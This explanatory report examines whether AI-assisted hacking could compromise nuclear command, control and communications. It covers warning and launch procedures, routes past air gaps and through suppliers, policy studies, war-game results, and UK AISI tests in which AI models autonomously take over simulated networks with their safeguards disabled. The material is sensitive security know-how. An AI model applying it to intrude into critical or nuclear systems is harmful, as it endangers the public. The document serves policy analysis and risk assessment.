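# Will AI-enabled cyber operations threaten nuclear command, control and communications?

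## What nuclear command and control does, and how hacking could affect it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, command posts and links that a nuclear-armed state uses to watch for attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its nuclear forces. Those forces depend on it. For example, a submerged submarine crew cannot know that a war has begun or ended unless it receives a message. Analysts disagree about whether hackers, now aided by AI, could compromise NC3 badly enough to bring about nuclear use.

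### The parts of the system

Most public knowledge of NC3 concerns the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, repeats an estimate that US NC3 comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Infrared satellites and large radars watch for missile launches. Command posts include the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, bunkers inside mountains and a small fleet of converted airliners, which can take over if an attack destroys the posts on the ground. These systems communicate over secure telephone lines, undersea cables, jam-resistant satellites and very-low-frequency radio, which reaches submerged submarines. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the five functions that the Pentagon assigns to NC3: monitoring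 the situation, planning, making decisions, directing the forces (which includes ordering them to stop) and managing their training, deployment and upkeep.

The US armed services built the nuclear command and control system piece by piece from the 1950s on. Much of it consists of legacy systems, older equipment still in service that often predates modern networking. The Pentagon is now replacing much of this equipment. The Congressional Budget Office expects maintaining and modernizing the system to cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034.

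Russia's command and control system, like the American one, is a sprawling holdover from the Cold War, while China's is simpler and has less old hardware to work around, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*. India and Pakistan have fewer command hubs, close to their political centers, so losing one could matter more. British prime ministers write letters to their submarine captains telling them what to do if all communication fails. There is no public evidence that American captains carry anything similar.

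Much of the detail is secret, even for the American system. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *What ‘A House of Dynamite’ Gets Right and Wrong* (2025), which checks a feature film against the public record, can call the film's launch procedures only "generally plausible". The rules for certifying NC3 equipment and the workings of the modern locks on the weapons are classified. Outsiders rely on official summaries, old documents and interviews with former officials, and they know far more about procedures than about software.

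### From a warning to an order

A missile fired at the United States from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to arrive, according to the Congressional Research Service's note on launch authority. A missile fired from a submarine near the American coast might take half that time.

Satellites are the first to detect a missile launch, usually within minutes of liftoff, when their infrared sensors pick up the heat of the burning rocket motor. A 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear forces, covers how operators handle that signal. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy, which its director describes in Hayes (2026), *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*. Newer rules may have replaced parts of it. Operators first pick the event out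 from aurora, solar glare and other interference. They then use the launch point and heading to work out whether it threatens anyone, and notify the command centers. They can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but can't reduce it to zero.

Radar detects the missile next, several minutes into the flight, once the missile has climbed above the horizon of the big early-warning stations in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain. Confirming a missile warning with two physically different kinds of sensor is called dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect heat, while radar detects radio waves reflected off an object, so a patch of sunlight that fools the satellites should not show up on radar.

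Officers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, then judge whether North America is under attack. If the evidence holds up, a series of conferences follows over secure lines. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes one conference to assess the data, another to confirm the launch and settle on a response, and a last one to oversee the sending of orders. The president takes part, along with the defense secretary and the country's top military commanders, who can advise, but the president alone makes the decision. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper.

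A military aide who stays close to the president carries prepared war plans in a satchel called the "football". The president can pick one, ask STRATCOM for an alternative if time allows, or wait. To order a strike, he proves his identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit". The Pentagon's command center and STRATCOM then turn the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order, and send it over several radio and satellite paths at once. The crews that receive it check it against sealed codes they already hold. Two people must act together, and most of the weapons have electronic locks, called permissive action links, that open only to an authenticated command. Nobody can call a land-based missile back after launch.

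The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, estimates that the launch process takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. If incoming missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, everything from the first detection of their heat to the president's order must therefore fit into 28 minutes for a land-based launch or 18 for a submarine launch. Detection and radar confirmation take the first several minutes. Assessment and briefing take more, though there is no firm public figure for how long. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis estimates two or three minutes at best, after the time officers lose establishing that the attack is real. If the incoming missiles take only 15 minutes to arrive, every step up to the order must fit into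 13 minutes, even for a land-based launch.

This deadline applies only to the choice to fire the land-based missiles before incoming warheads hit them. The United States also has a second-strike capability, meaning that it can retaliate after a nuclear attack, because its submarines are hard to find and its bombers can leave their bases early. Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the president may therefore "ride out" an attack and respond later. Waiting guards against retaliating over a false alarm, but if the alarm is real, it means accepting nuclear explosions on American soil. It also requires enough of NC3 to survive to transmit the order. The Navy therefore flies relay aircraft that trail long wire antennas and can reach submerged submarines when ground stations have been destroyed.

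### Always and never

American doctrine requires the command and control system to ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. According to Hays, these requirements are officially called positive control and negative control.

A safeguard that serves one demand tends to make the other harder to meet. A lock that needs a code stops a rogue officer, but it also stops a loyal crew whose code never arrives. Measures that guarantee retaliation tend to make negative control harder. If the command posts on the ground stop communicating, a senior officer aboard an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under classified rules, and the crew can send launch commands to the missile silos from the air. This means an enemy can't prevent retaliation by destroying a few buildings, but it also adds people, radios and computers from which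 a valid order can come, and negative control has to hold at every one of them.

The same trade-off appears in the warning system. For shorter-range missiles aimed at forces overseas, commanders want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. Warnings of an attack on North America must be unambiguous. In peacetime, an operator in the overseas system must take two separate actions to release a report. Hayes found in the STRATCOM instruction that the site commander may cut this to one in a crisis or war.

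A hacker could defeat the "always" demand by blocking a genuine order, or the "never" demand by getting a weapon to accept a forged one. Defenders can add communication paths to make genuine orders harder to block, but they then have more equipment to protect against forged orders.

### What a cyber operation needs

A cyber operation is an intrusion, disruption or deception carried out through computer systems. It is AI-enabled if AI does some or all of the work. To break into a system and change what it does, an attacker needs three things. The first is access, meaning a way to get data or code to the target. The second is a usable flaw in the software, hardware, settings or staff habits that lets the attacker do what the owner never permitted. The third is a payload, the code or false data that produces the intended effect.

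It is easy to underestimate how hard the payload is to build. Crashing a computer may take little more than bad input. Making a warning display show a believable missile raid is much harder, because the false tracks have to arrive in the right format, obey the physics of missile flight and agree with data from other sensors. An attacker would want to rehearse that on a copy of the equipment, but copies of NORAD's equipment are not for sale.

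Defenders try to shrink the attack surface, which comprises all the points where an attacker could try to enter or influence a system. The best-known method is an air gap, the absence of any network connection between a system and the internet or other outside networks. An air gap removes remote access over a network, but it does not fix the system's flaws, and an attacker may still reach them through a memory stick, a maintenance technician's laptop, a component tampered with at the factory, or an insider. An air gap also usually prevents the attacker from communicating with his code once it is inside. He then cannot see whether it arrived, correct it or choose when to trigger it, so the code must contain all its instructions from the start.

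Not all of NC3 can sit behind an air gap, because radio receivers and radars have to take in signals from outside. Without breaking into a computer, an enemy can jam them or attempt spoofing, which means feeding a system or a person false data that appears to come from a trusted source. Older analogue equipment is somewhat protected because modern malware can do little to it. Hays sees the growing risk where old equipment connects to new digital parts.

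An attacker who gets in can harm NC3 in three broad ways, by compromising the confidentiality, availability or integrity of its data.

Spying breaks confidentiality. The intruder copies war plans or the patrol areas of submarines, and every screen and radio goes on working as before.

Disruption makes systems or data unavailable by cutting links or crashing machines. To guard against this, the American system sends warning data over a fast peacetime path and, in parallel, over a slower one that can survive more damage. If data lines or computers fail, staff at the sensor sites read out the information by voice in set formats. These backups keep information flowing but add minutes of delay when time is already short.

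Attacks on integrity falsify data. Dual phenomenology, which checks infrared satellite data against radar data, makes these attacks much harder. An attacker would have to either feed matching false data to both types of sensor at the same time or corrupt a computer beyond the point where the two data streams meet. The second approach would bypass the sensors' independence, as happened by accident in 1979, when a training tape at NORAD produced a false warning. Forging a launch order is a separate task, because the message would have to carry valid codes and pass the crews' checks.

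### Three routes to nuclear use

None of these harms amounts to a nuclear explosion. Something further has to happen, and there are three routes by which it might.

Deliberate use means that a leader who broadly understands the situation decides to use nuclear weapons, either in a first strike or in response to one. Hacking could affect that decision if, for example, a government believed its cyberattacks had crippled a rival's ability to retaliate.

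Inadvertent use, or inadvertent escalation, results from a misread action or from the unforeseen effects of conventional fighting. Leaders give a valid order based on a false belief, or the conflict escalates in a way that neither side intended. For example, a state might mistake an intrusion meant for spying for the start of an attack. Launching in response to a false warning is also inadvertent use, though some writers call it an accident.

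In accidental use, a technical fault, a mistake or an unauthorized act launches or detonates a weapon without a valid order. Films about hackers launching missiles depict this route. The codes, locks and two-person rules guard most directly against it.

### What AI might add

AI could change the cyber threat to NC3 in four ways. It could find flaws in software faster than human specialists can, including in old code that few people still understand. It could run intrusions, choosing and carrying out each step inside a network with little human direction. It could fabricate evidence, such as false sensor data or the faked recordings and images that Dumbacher fears could distort leaders' perceptions in a crisis. Finally, AI installed inside NC3 could itself be attacked through corrupted training data or misleading inputs. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command,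 Control & Communications*, report that missile-warning systems already use rule-based AI to identify launches and that a NORAD program merges data from more than 300 sensors into one picture.

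## The case that cyber operations could undermine nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on a rival believing that an attack would bring unbearable retaliation. A cyber operation could undermine deterrence by enabling nuclear use, for example by faking an attack warning or helping thieves reach a weapon. It could also disable nuclear forces by cutting their communications or sabotaging their missiles.

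### The warning from former officials

In 2016 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) convened a study group on both dangers, chaired by former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz, former US senator Sam Nunn and former British defense secretary Des Browne. The members included General Eugene Habiger, who had commanded US nuclear forces, and academics such as Scott Sagan, a historian of nuclear accidents, and Herb Lin, a cyber policy specialist. *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018) presents the results, though members did not have to endorse every point. The group centered its discussion on four scenarios.

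In the first scenario, screens at NORAD show many incoming missiles during a crisis with Russia. The president knows that hackers may have faked the data but has only minutes to decide how to respond.

In the second scenario, Russian commanders receive an unlikely warning of an American attack and try to check it with their US counterparts, but a cyberattack has taken down the lines. A similar cyberattack could cut leaders off from their own forces.

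In the third scenario, someone plants malicious code in a component of a weapon or missile at the factory. The code might stop the weapon from working. Discovering it during a crisis could be just as harmful, because leaders would not know how many other weapons were affected. Even a false claim to have planted such code could shake their confidence in the weapons if it was believable.

In the fourth, security systems fail at a European base that stores American nuclear weapons, and weeks later a weapon turns out to be missing.

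Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer call all four plausible, but they knew of no publicly disclosed cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system. Their evidence consists of accidents and of attacks on other targets. In 2010, for example, a computer hardware failure caused the US Air Force to lose contact with 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming for about 45 minutes. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer write that a cyberattack "could have done the same". The incident shows that one fault can cut the normal link to a whole squadron, but not that an outsider could produce such a fault. American airborne command posts also exist partly to reach the silos when the ground links fail.

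The group's main conclusion was that better cybersecurity cannot solve the problem alone. Defenders can't inspect every chip, be sure every employee is loyal or run nuclear forces without outside services such as the electric grid. The Pentagon's 2018 policy review described NC3 as "assured and effective", but Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer reply that such a judgment can only be true at the time someone makes it. They want governments to plan on the assumption that intruders may already be inside these systems.

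Their first recommendation is therefore to give leaders more time to decide, possibly by taking some missiles off high alert. The group debated letting a president order retaliation that would begin only after a delay of perhaps ten hours, and that the president could cancel if the warning proved false. Supporters thought this would preserve deterrence. Critics feared it would make ordering a nuclear strike easier, and that a leak of the order could provoke the other side to attack. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer also recommend talks with Russia, international norms against hacking nuclear systems, more varied equipment (some of it non-digital) and regular reviews of how hackers might help thieves.

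*Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, lists 13 areas open to attack. Several are communication links, including those between allied command centers. Others are data that a missile or its crew relies on, such as targeting instructions, satellite navigation, weather reports and a submarine's position. The list also includes laboratories, assembly plants, transport and autonomous systems. An attacker who altered targeting data might go unnoticed until launch.

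Unal and Lewis consider rival states the biggest threat. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think a non-state group or a third country would more plausibly fake a missile raid, and they expect a state to blind the warning sensors to hide a real attack. Some experts also worry about hackers attacking the weapons directly. Futter, a political scientist who sat on the NTI group, quotes a 2015 commission that asked whether hackers might obtain launch codes or get passwords from an insider.

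None of the four NTI scenarios involves AI. Unal and Lewis expected AI to help defenders but also to make nuclear systems more complex. They warned of automation bias, in which operators accept a machine's output without question, and of governments handing decisions to software that learns from experience instead of following fixed rules.

### Why secrecy could make a crisis more dangerous

All these scenarios involve something going visibly wrong, but the political scientists Gartzke and Lindsay argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016) that the most dangerous intrusion is one the victim never notices. They generally side with the skeptics on cyberwar, because they think hacking mostly supports other kinds of power and rarely decides anything by itself, but they make an exception for NC3.

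Their argument starts from the premise that nuclear weapons are unusual because a state can show them off without weakening them. An enemy who learns about a conventional war plan can prepare for it, but has almost no defense against a nuclear missile even after learning about it. The Soviet Union, for example, paraded its missiles through Red Square even though it was secretive about nearly everything else.

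This openness helps keep the peace. According to one influential theory, wars often start because the two sides disagree about who would win or how destructive the war would be. When both can see that a war would be ruinous, they have good reason to settle.

Cyber exploits are useful for fighting but poor for making threats. If an attacker describes a flaw in enough detail to be believed, the target can fix it, but if he stays vague, the target can't distinguish the threat from a bluff. Stuxnet, the code that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, took years to develop, and defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

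If one state secretly disables part of another's NC3, the victim goes on relying on a deterrent that no longer works. The attacker knows that the balance of power has shifted but can't say so without losing the advantage.

An example with invented numbers shows how two rational governments could end up at war this way. States A and B both want an island worth 10 points. A state that backs down gets 0. If neither backs down, they fight, and B loses 200 points. A loses 100 if B's nuclear missiles work. If the missiles fail, A gains a net 5 points, because it wins the island but suffers losses in a conventional war.

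Before any hacking, both governments know that B's missiles work. B has staked its reputation on the island and thinks there is a 98 percent chance that A will back down. Standing firm is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 5.8 points to B, which is better than backing down. A can see that B won't back down and that A would lose 100 points in a war, so A backs down and there is no war.

Next, A secretly plants an exploit that it is 98 percent sure will stop B's missiles. War is now worth 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 100 = 2.9 points to A, so A would rather fight than back down. B doesn't know about the exploit, so it still values standing firm at 5.8 points and expects A to back down. Both stand firm and go to war. B would have backed down if it had known about the exploit, but if A had revealed it, B would have repaired the flaw.

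The example also shows that the argument depends on demanding conditions. A must be at least 95 percent sure that its exploit will work for standing firm to be its better choice. If A would lose 1,000 points instead of 100 when the missiles work, it must be 99.5 percent sure. B must have almost no suspicion, because it would back down if it thought there was even a 5 percent chance that A would stand firm. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that states will come to suspect that their deterrents are compromised, and that this may make them more careful, but they expect most victims to underestimate the problem.

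A victim that discovers the intrusion but can't remove the exploit may accept a worse deal, or it may launch before it loses control of more weapons. If it can remove the exploit, the original balance returns, but the victim now knows how hostile its rival is, which may worsen the crisis. Gartzke and Lindsay think the riskiest pairing is a state skilled at hacking against one with a small arsenal and weak defenses, such as the United States against North Korea. They think the overall increase in the risk of nuclear war is slight, and deserves attention only because such a war would be so terrible.

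### North Korean missiles

A left-of-launch operation is an attempt to disable an adversary's missiles, by cyber or other means, before they are fired. One may already have taken place against North Korea. Unal and Lewis cite reports that the United States got into parts of North Korea's missile systems and caused tests to fail. Lindsay (2019) writes more cautiously in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that the United States "may have" used cyber and electronic attacks to alter data in those systems.

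New missiles often fail because of faulty engines, bad welds or guidance errors, so an observer who sees one break up in flight can't tell whether it was sabotaged. Even if sabotage did cause some of the test failures, that wouldn't show that the United States could stop a salvo in wartime. Lindsay describes left-of-launch methods as "fraught with difficulty".

Such operations could save cities if North Korea were about to fire. Disabling even some of its few missiles might prevent enormous loss of life, possibly without bombing the launch sites. Gartzke and Lindsay acknowledge how attractive this is to the stronger state, but they object that the same hidden advantage makes war more likely, because North Korea's leaders might press a crisis too far, not knowing that their missiles won't work.

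Public reports of sabotage make North Korea's leaders less likely to be overconfident, but give them more reason to fire early. Schneider (2026) suggests in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that a new nuclear state like North Korea might need only "a small nudge" to strike first if it feared losing control of its weapons. She points to its 2022 nuclear law, which threatens preemptive use if leaders judge that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is coming.

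### What players did in war games

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state facing an equally strong rival. In the first scenario, the rival stirred up a revolt in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, the rival invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

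The researchers randomly told some teams that they had an exploit that would probably cut off the rival's ability to launch nuclear weapons, for an unknown length of time. They told others that the rival had the same exploit against them, that both sides had it, or that neither did.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
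|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | not given one | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | not given one | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, only teams with an exploit used them. Just over 30 percent of the teams given no exploit still included one in their plans, apparently assuming that their state would have it and that it would work.

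The exploit also encouraged other attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to disable the rival's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyberattack alone, 19 combined it with other military action, such as air strikes, and four planned military action without a cyberattack.

Knowing about a vulnerability tended to make players more restrained about nuclear weapons. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said it had this effect. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. No team's plan gave fear of the vulnerability as a reason for using nuclear weapons. But many teams responded by letting lower-level commanders launch, or even by automating the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the rival successfully attacked its NC3, even if the rival had not launched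 a nuclear attack.

These results support half of Gartzke and Lindsay's argument. Teams with a secret advantage became bolder, and Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since the briefing described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same uncertain terms. In the invented example above, if A is overconfident and believes that its exploit is 98 percent reliable when the true figure is 60 percent, a war that looks worth 2.9 points to A is really worth −37.

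The games could not test what happens when two sides with different beliefs confront each other. Teams faced no live opponent, and the vulnerable ones knew that they were vulnerable, whereas Gartzke and Lindsay's most dangerous case requires a victim who doesn't know. The restraint that teams showed is better evidence of how a victim would act after discovering an intrusion that it can't fix. Even then, the finding may not apply to North Korea, because the players led a state as strong as its rival, with missiles, submarines and bombers to fall back on.

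It is uncertain how well the players represent real leaders. More than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only 16 percent called themselves nuclear experts, and no lives depended on their choices. The exploit was also deliberately extreme. Schneider and colleagues say it would be unlikely to exist unless a state had a highly centralized NC3 with very few backups. The differences between groups are more informative than the absolute numbers because the exploit was assigned at random. But the 115 teams were split into four groups, so the 21 percent that used nuclear weapons was only about six teams.

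### Restraint in real cyber conflicts

Outside the nuclear setting, cyber operations have rarely made crises more violent. Schneider finds this pattern in data on large numbers of cyber incidents, studies of hacking during conventional wars, other war games and survey experiments. Some cyber operations may even have calmed a crisis by giving a government an option short of force. Researchers offer several explanations. Most cyberattacks cause little lasting physical damage, and they seem to provoke less anger than bombs do. Useful exploits are hard to build and keep working. States also share networks and may hesitate to damage systems they depend on themselves.

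Some specialists dispute the pattern. Buchanan (2017), in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*, rejects Joshua Rovner's similar conclusion that states use cyber capabilities openly and suffer little blowback. A more basic problem is that no nuclear power is known to have disabled another's NC3 during a crisis. Restraint after an attack on a power company is weak evidence of how a government would react if it thought it was losing control of its nuclear weapons.

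States have at least considered such attacks. Gartzke and Lindsay describe Canopy Wing, a secret American Cold War program known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. It reportedly included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to use computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines.

Schneider herself doubts that cyberattacks will have the "Armageddon effects" that many people fear. Modern warning networks have many overlapping sensors, so disabling one achieves little, and the few most important command centers are very hard to reach. She worries more about an attacker who leaves the equipment running and corrupts its data, because operators who find a few false readings may stop trusting the rest.

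## Whether attackers using AI could get into protected nuclear systems

### The case that the systems are out of reach

Skeptics first argue that attackers would struggle to gain access. The most sensitive nuclear networks have no connection to the internet. Much of their equipment is decades old and unlike anything an attacker can buy and take apart. Several independent links can carry the same order, so an attacker would have to understand and defeat each of them, which could take years of intelligence work. Unal (2018) wrote in *Cyber Armageddon* that attacking nuclear weapons systems would require "extraordinary state-level capabilities".

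Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken a rival's NC3, but he sees three obstacles. States probably defend these networks better than almost any others, and will use AI to do it. An attacker would probably need access for a long time, which risks discovery and a dangerous reaction. The attacker also can't test malware on the real network, because a test might look like the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker would have to rehearse on a model of the network, which would only be as accurate as the intelligence used to build it.

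Winter-Levy thinks a successful operation might delay a response, giving the attacker more time to hunt for submarines and mobile missiles. Cutting leaders off from their forces might still not prevent retaliation. Britain gives its submarine captains letters telling them what to do if an attack destroys the government, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation in that situation.

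These obstacles are greatest for an attacker who wants to disable a whole NC3 system before a first strike, because nearly every part of it has to fail at once. An attacker who only wants to spy, or to make operators doubt their data, may need just one way in.

The protection that backup links provide also depends on how hard each one is to attack. Suppose, for illustration, that five links can carry a launch order and an attacker has a 50 percent chance of blocking each one. If the links are independent, the chance of blocking all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. If AI raised the chance for each link to 90 percent, the chance of blocking all five would be about 59 percent. Engineers want backups that differ from one another because a single exploit might block all five links if they used the same flawed chip.

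### Crossing an air gap

Unal lists the supply chain, poor design and altered hardware or software as possible ways into closed networks. She adds that an insider could plant malware that stays dormant for months or years.

Attackers have crossed air gaps. Stuxnet reached an isolated Iranian plant on removable drives. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into an American military laptop in the Middle East, and the malware spread to classified networks. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, disclosed the breach in *Defending a New Domain* (2010) and blamed a foreign intelligence agency.

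Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017) that in the 1990s the Pentagon found a serious security hole in NC3 itself, which could have let outsiders take control of a radio transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines. Blair learned this from interviews with military officials. He wrote that the Navy then required crews to confirm any unexpected order through a second source before acting on it. If his account is right, isolation failed in this case, but there is no sign that anyone exploited the hole.

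The age of these systems is also weak protection. Unfamiliar equipment slows an attacker who has no manual and no machine to practice on, but a spy can get around that by stealing the designs or recruiting a maintenance technician. The designers of many older systems assumed that anyone with access was authorized. When someone finds a flaw, the manufacturer may no longer exist to fix it.

### What US government reviews tested

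In January 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*. It concluded that the United States could not be confident that its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated and well-funded rival. Pentagon test teams had regularly defeated military systems with tools downloaded from the internet. The board did not test NC3, but it warned that most nuclear systems had never been assessed end to end against the most capable class of attacker, and it urged the Pentagon to make protecting them a priority.

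The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined weapon systems under development in its October 2018 report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*. It found that Pentagon testers had discovered serious flaws in nearly all the systems they tested between 2012 and 2017. In one case, two testers got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Some program officials believed their systems were secure and dismissed the results as unrealistic.

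GAO reviewed test reports and interviewed officials but did no hacking itself, and it did not name the systems, so its findings can't show how secure NC3 is. But they are a reason to be wary when officials say a military system is safe, especially since the testers had far less time than a foreign intelligence service would.

A September 2022 GAO report, *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*, found that the agency that builds and maintains American warheads and its contractors had not fully adopted basic practices for managing cyber risk. GAO reviewed management practices but did not run test attacks or examine the military's command links.

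The most relevant assessments are secret. A 2017 law requires STRATCOM and US Cyber Command to assess the cyber resilience of the nuclear command and control system every year, but the public does not know what they test or find.

### Replacing old equipment

The Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which sends launch messages to American nuclear forces, shows why the military can't rely on old equipment forever. In 2016 GAO reported that the system ran on a 1970s IBM computer with eight-inch floppy disks, and that spare parts were hard to find. The Air Force replaced the disks with secure solid-state storage in 2019. The officer in charge of the system told C4ISRNET, a defense news outlet, "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." Lacking an IP address, which identifies a device on a network, protects the system from the usual remote attacks, but a tampered storage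 device or a disloyal technician could still compromise it.

New storage does not greatly change how such a system works. Herb Lin worries more about the functions that modernization adds. In *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021), he argues that users keep asking for more features, which require more software. More software contains more mistakes and creates more interactions between parts, too many for testers to check. Ten components can form 45 pairs, for example, while 20 can form 190. A modernized system may therefore be less secure even if each new part is better than the one it replaces. Lin accepts that the old equipment needs replacing, but wants the military to limit how many new functions it asks for.

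Schneider looks at the network's shape instead of the amount of software. A network with many small nodes and many paths between them can keep working after losing a large number of nodes, while one built around a few big hubs can fail after losing only a few of them.

Missile warning has become safer in one way and more exposed in another. For most of the nuclear age, it depended on a few satellites. Now it uses many kinds of sensor, and an attacker would need a separate exploit and way in for each. Software can also compare the sensors' readings and discard the ones that don't fit. But the sensors send their data to large processing centers, which are much more valuable targets than the sensors themselves.

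Schneider doubts that hackers could shut down such a center for long. Cutting its power or cooling would have only a brief effect if backups worked, and attackers usually have to be physically close to tap its cables or encrypted radio links. She worries more about false data, which may become easier to insert as militaries learn to deliver exploits by radio, without a network connection.

Command posts are few and have few links, partly because a state wants to limit the number of places from which anyone could order a launch. This makes the posts hard for attackers to reach, but also means that losing them could disable the whole network.

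Schneider's predictions, shown in the table, depend on both the shape of the network and entanglement, which is the use of the same satellites, links or command posts for nuclear and conventional missions.

| | A few large hubs with few paths | Many small nodes with many paths |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear and conventional systems entangled** | Highest chance of inadvertent use | Highest chance of accidental use |
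| **Nuclear and conventional systems separate** | Highest chance of deliberate use | Most resistant to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

Attackers are most likely to target a nuclear network deliberately when they are confident of the result. If the network is separate and depends on a few hubs, they know what they are hitting and may expect to cripple it. If the hubs also serve conventional forces, they may attack them to win a conventional battle and damage the nuclear system unintentionally. A dense network shared with conventional forces has no obvious target, but it is so complicated that even its operators may not foresee the effects of a fault.

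Routing the launch-message system's messages through a large data center that also served conventional forces would move the system toward the top left of the table. Replacing its floppy disks did not by itself move it to a different box.

Schneider derives the table from network theory and has not tested it against a set of real crises. The table also assumes that nodes that look different really are different. She notes that buying many sensors from one vendor could give them all the same weakness, like the shared chip in the five-link example.

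### What AI models have done on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practicing attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a weakly defended company network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a model from Anthropic became the first to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. The same model failed on Cooling Tower, a range that includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test showed little about how well it can attack industrial machinery.

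A month later, a newer version of the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Neither range had active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the models.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulated the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. The network had strong security settings, automated protection on its computers and a separate section for the research. Unlike in earlier ranges, the designers did not plant a route for the models to find. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test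 in five hours* (2026) gives the totals as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An older OpenAI model failed every time. AISI's chief executive said he had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Some conditions favored the models. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally limit their help with hacking. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), no human or AI team responded to the intrusion, one standard Windows protection was off, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. A router mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

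| | The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | Zero Energy | NC3, from public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker's starting point** | Already on the network | On the network, without an account | Outside, with the most sensitive networks closed |
| **Defenses** | No active defenders | Strong settings and automated protection, but nobody responding | Secret, with several independent links |
| **Equipment** | Office computers, plus industrial systems in Cooling Tower | Windows network without old equipment | Legacy systems mixed with newer digital parts |
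| **Goal** | Take over the network | Control the research section | Block an order, or make a false one or a false warning believable |

The ranges therefore tested how well a model moves through a network once inside, but not whether it could cross an air gap, master secret military equipment or convincingly fake a missile raid. Like a human hacker, a model running in a distant data center can't control code behind an air gap, though it could help write that code beforehand.

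The results matter more for the companies that supply NC3. Many contractors use ordinary business networks, some of which are probably less secure than Zero Energy. An attacker could use AI to search many of them at once for designs, passwords or a chance to tamper with an update. Attacking NC3 through its suppliers would then take less effort, and a state that already has skilled hackers could attempt it on a much larger scale.

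Results are more mixed in tests on real products. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra challenges involving real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite". OpenAI nevertheless gives GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical". OpenAI defines this level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

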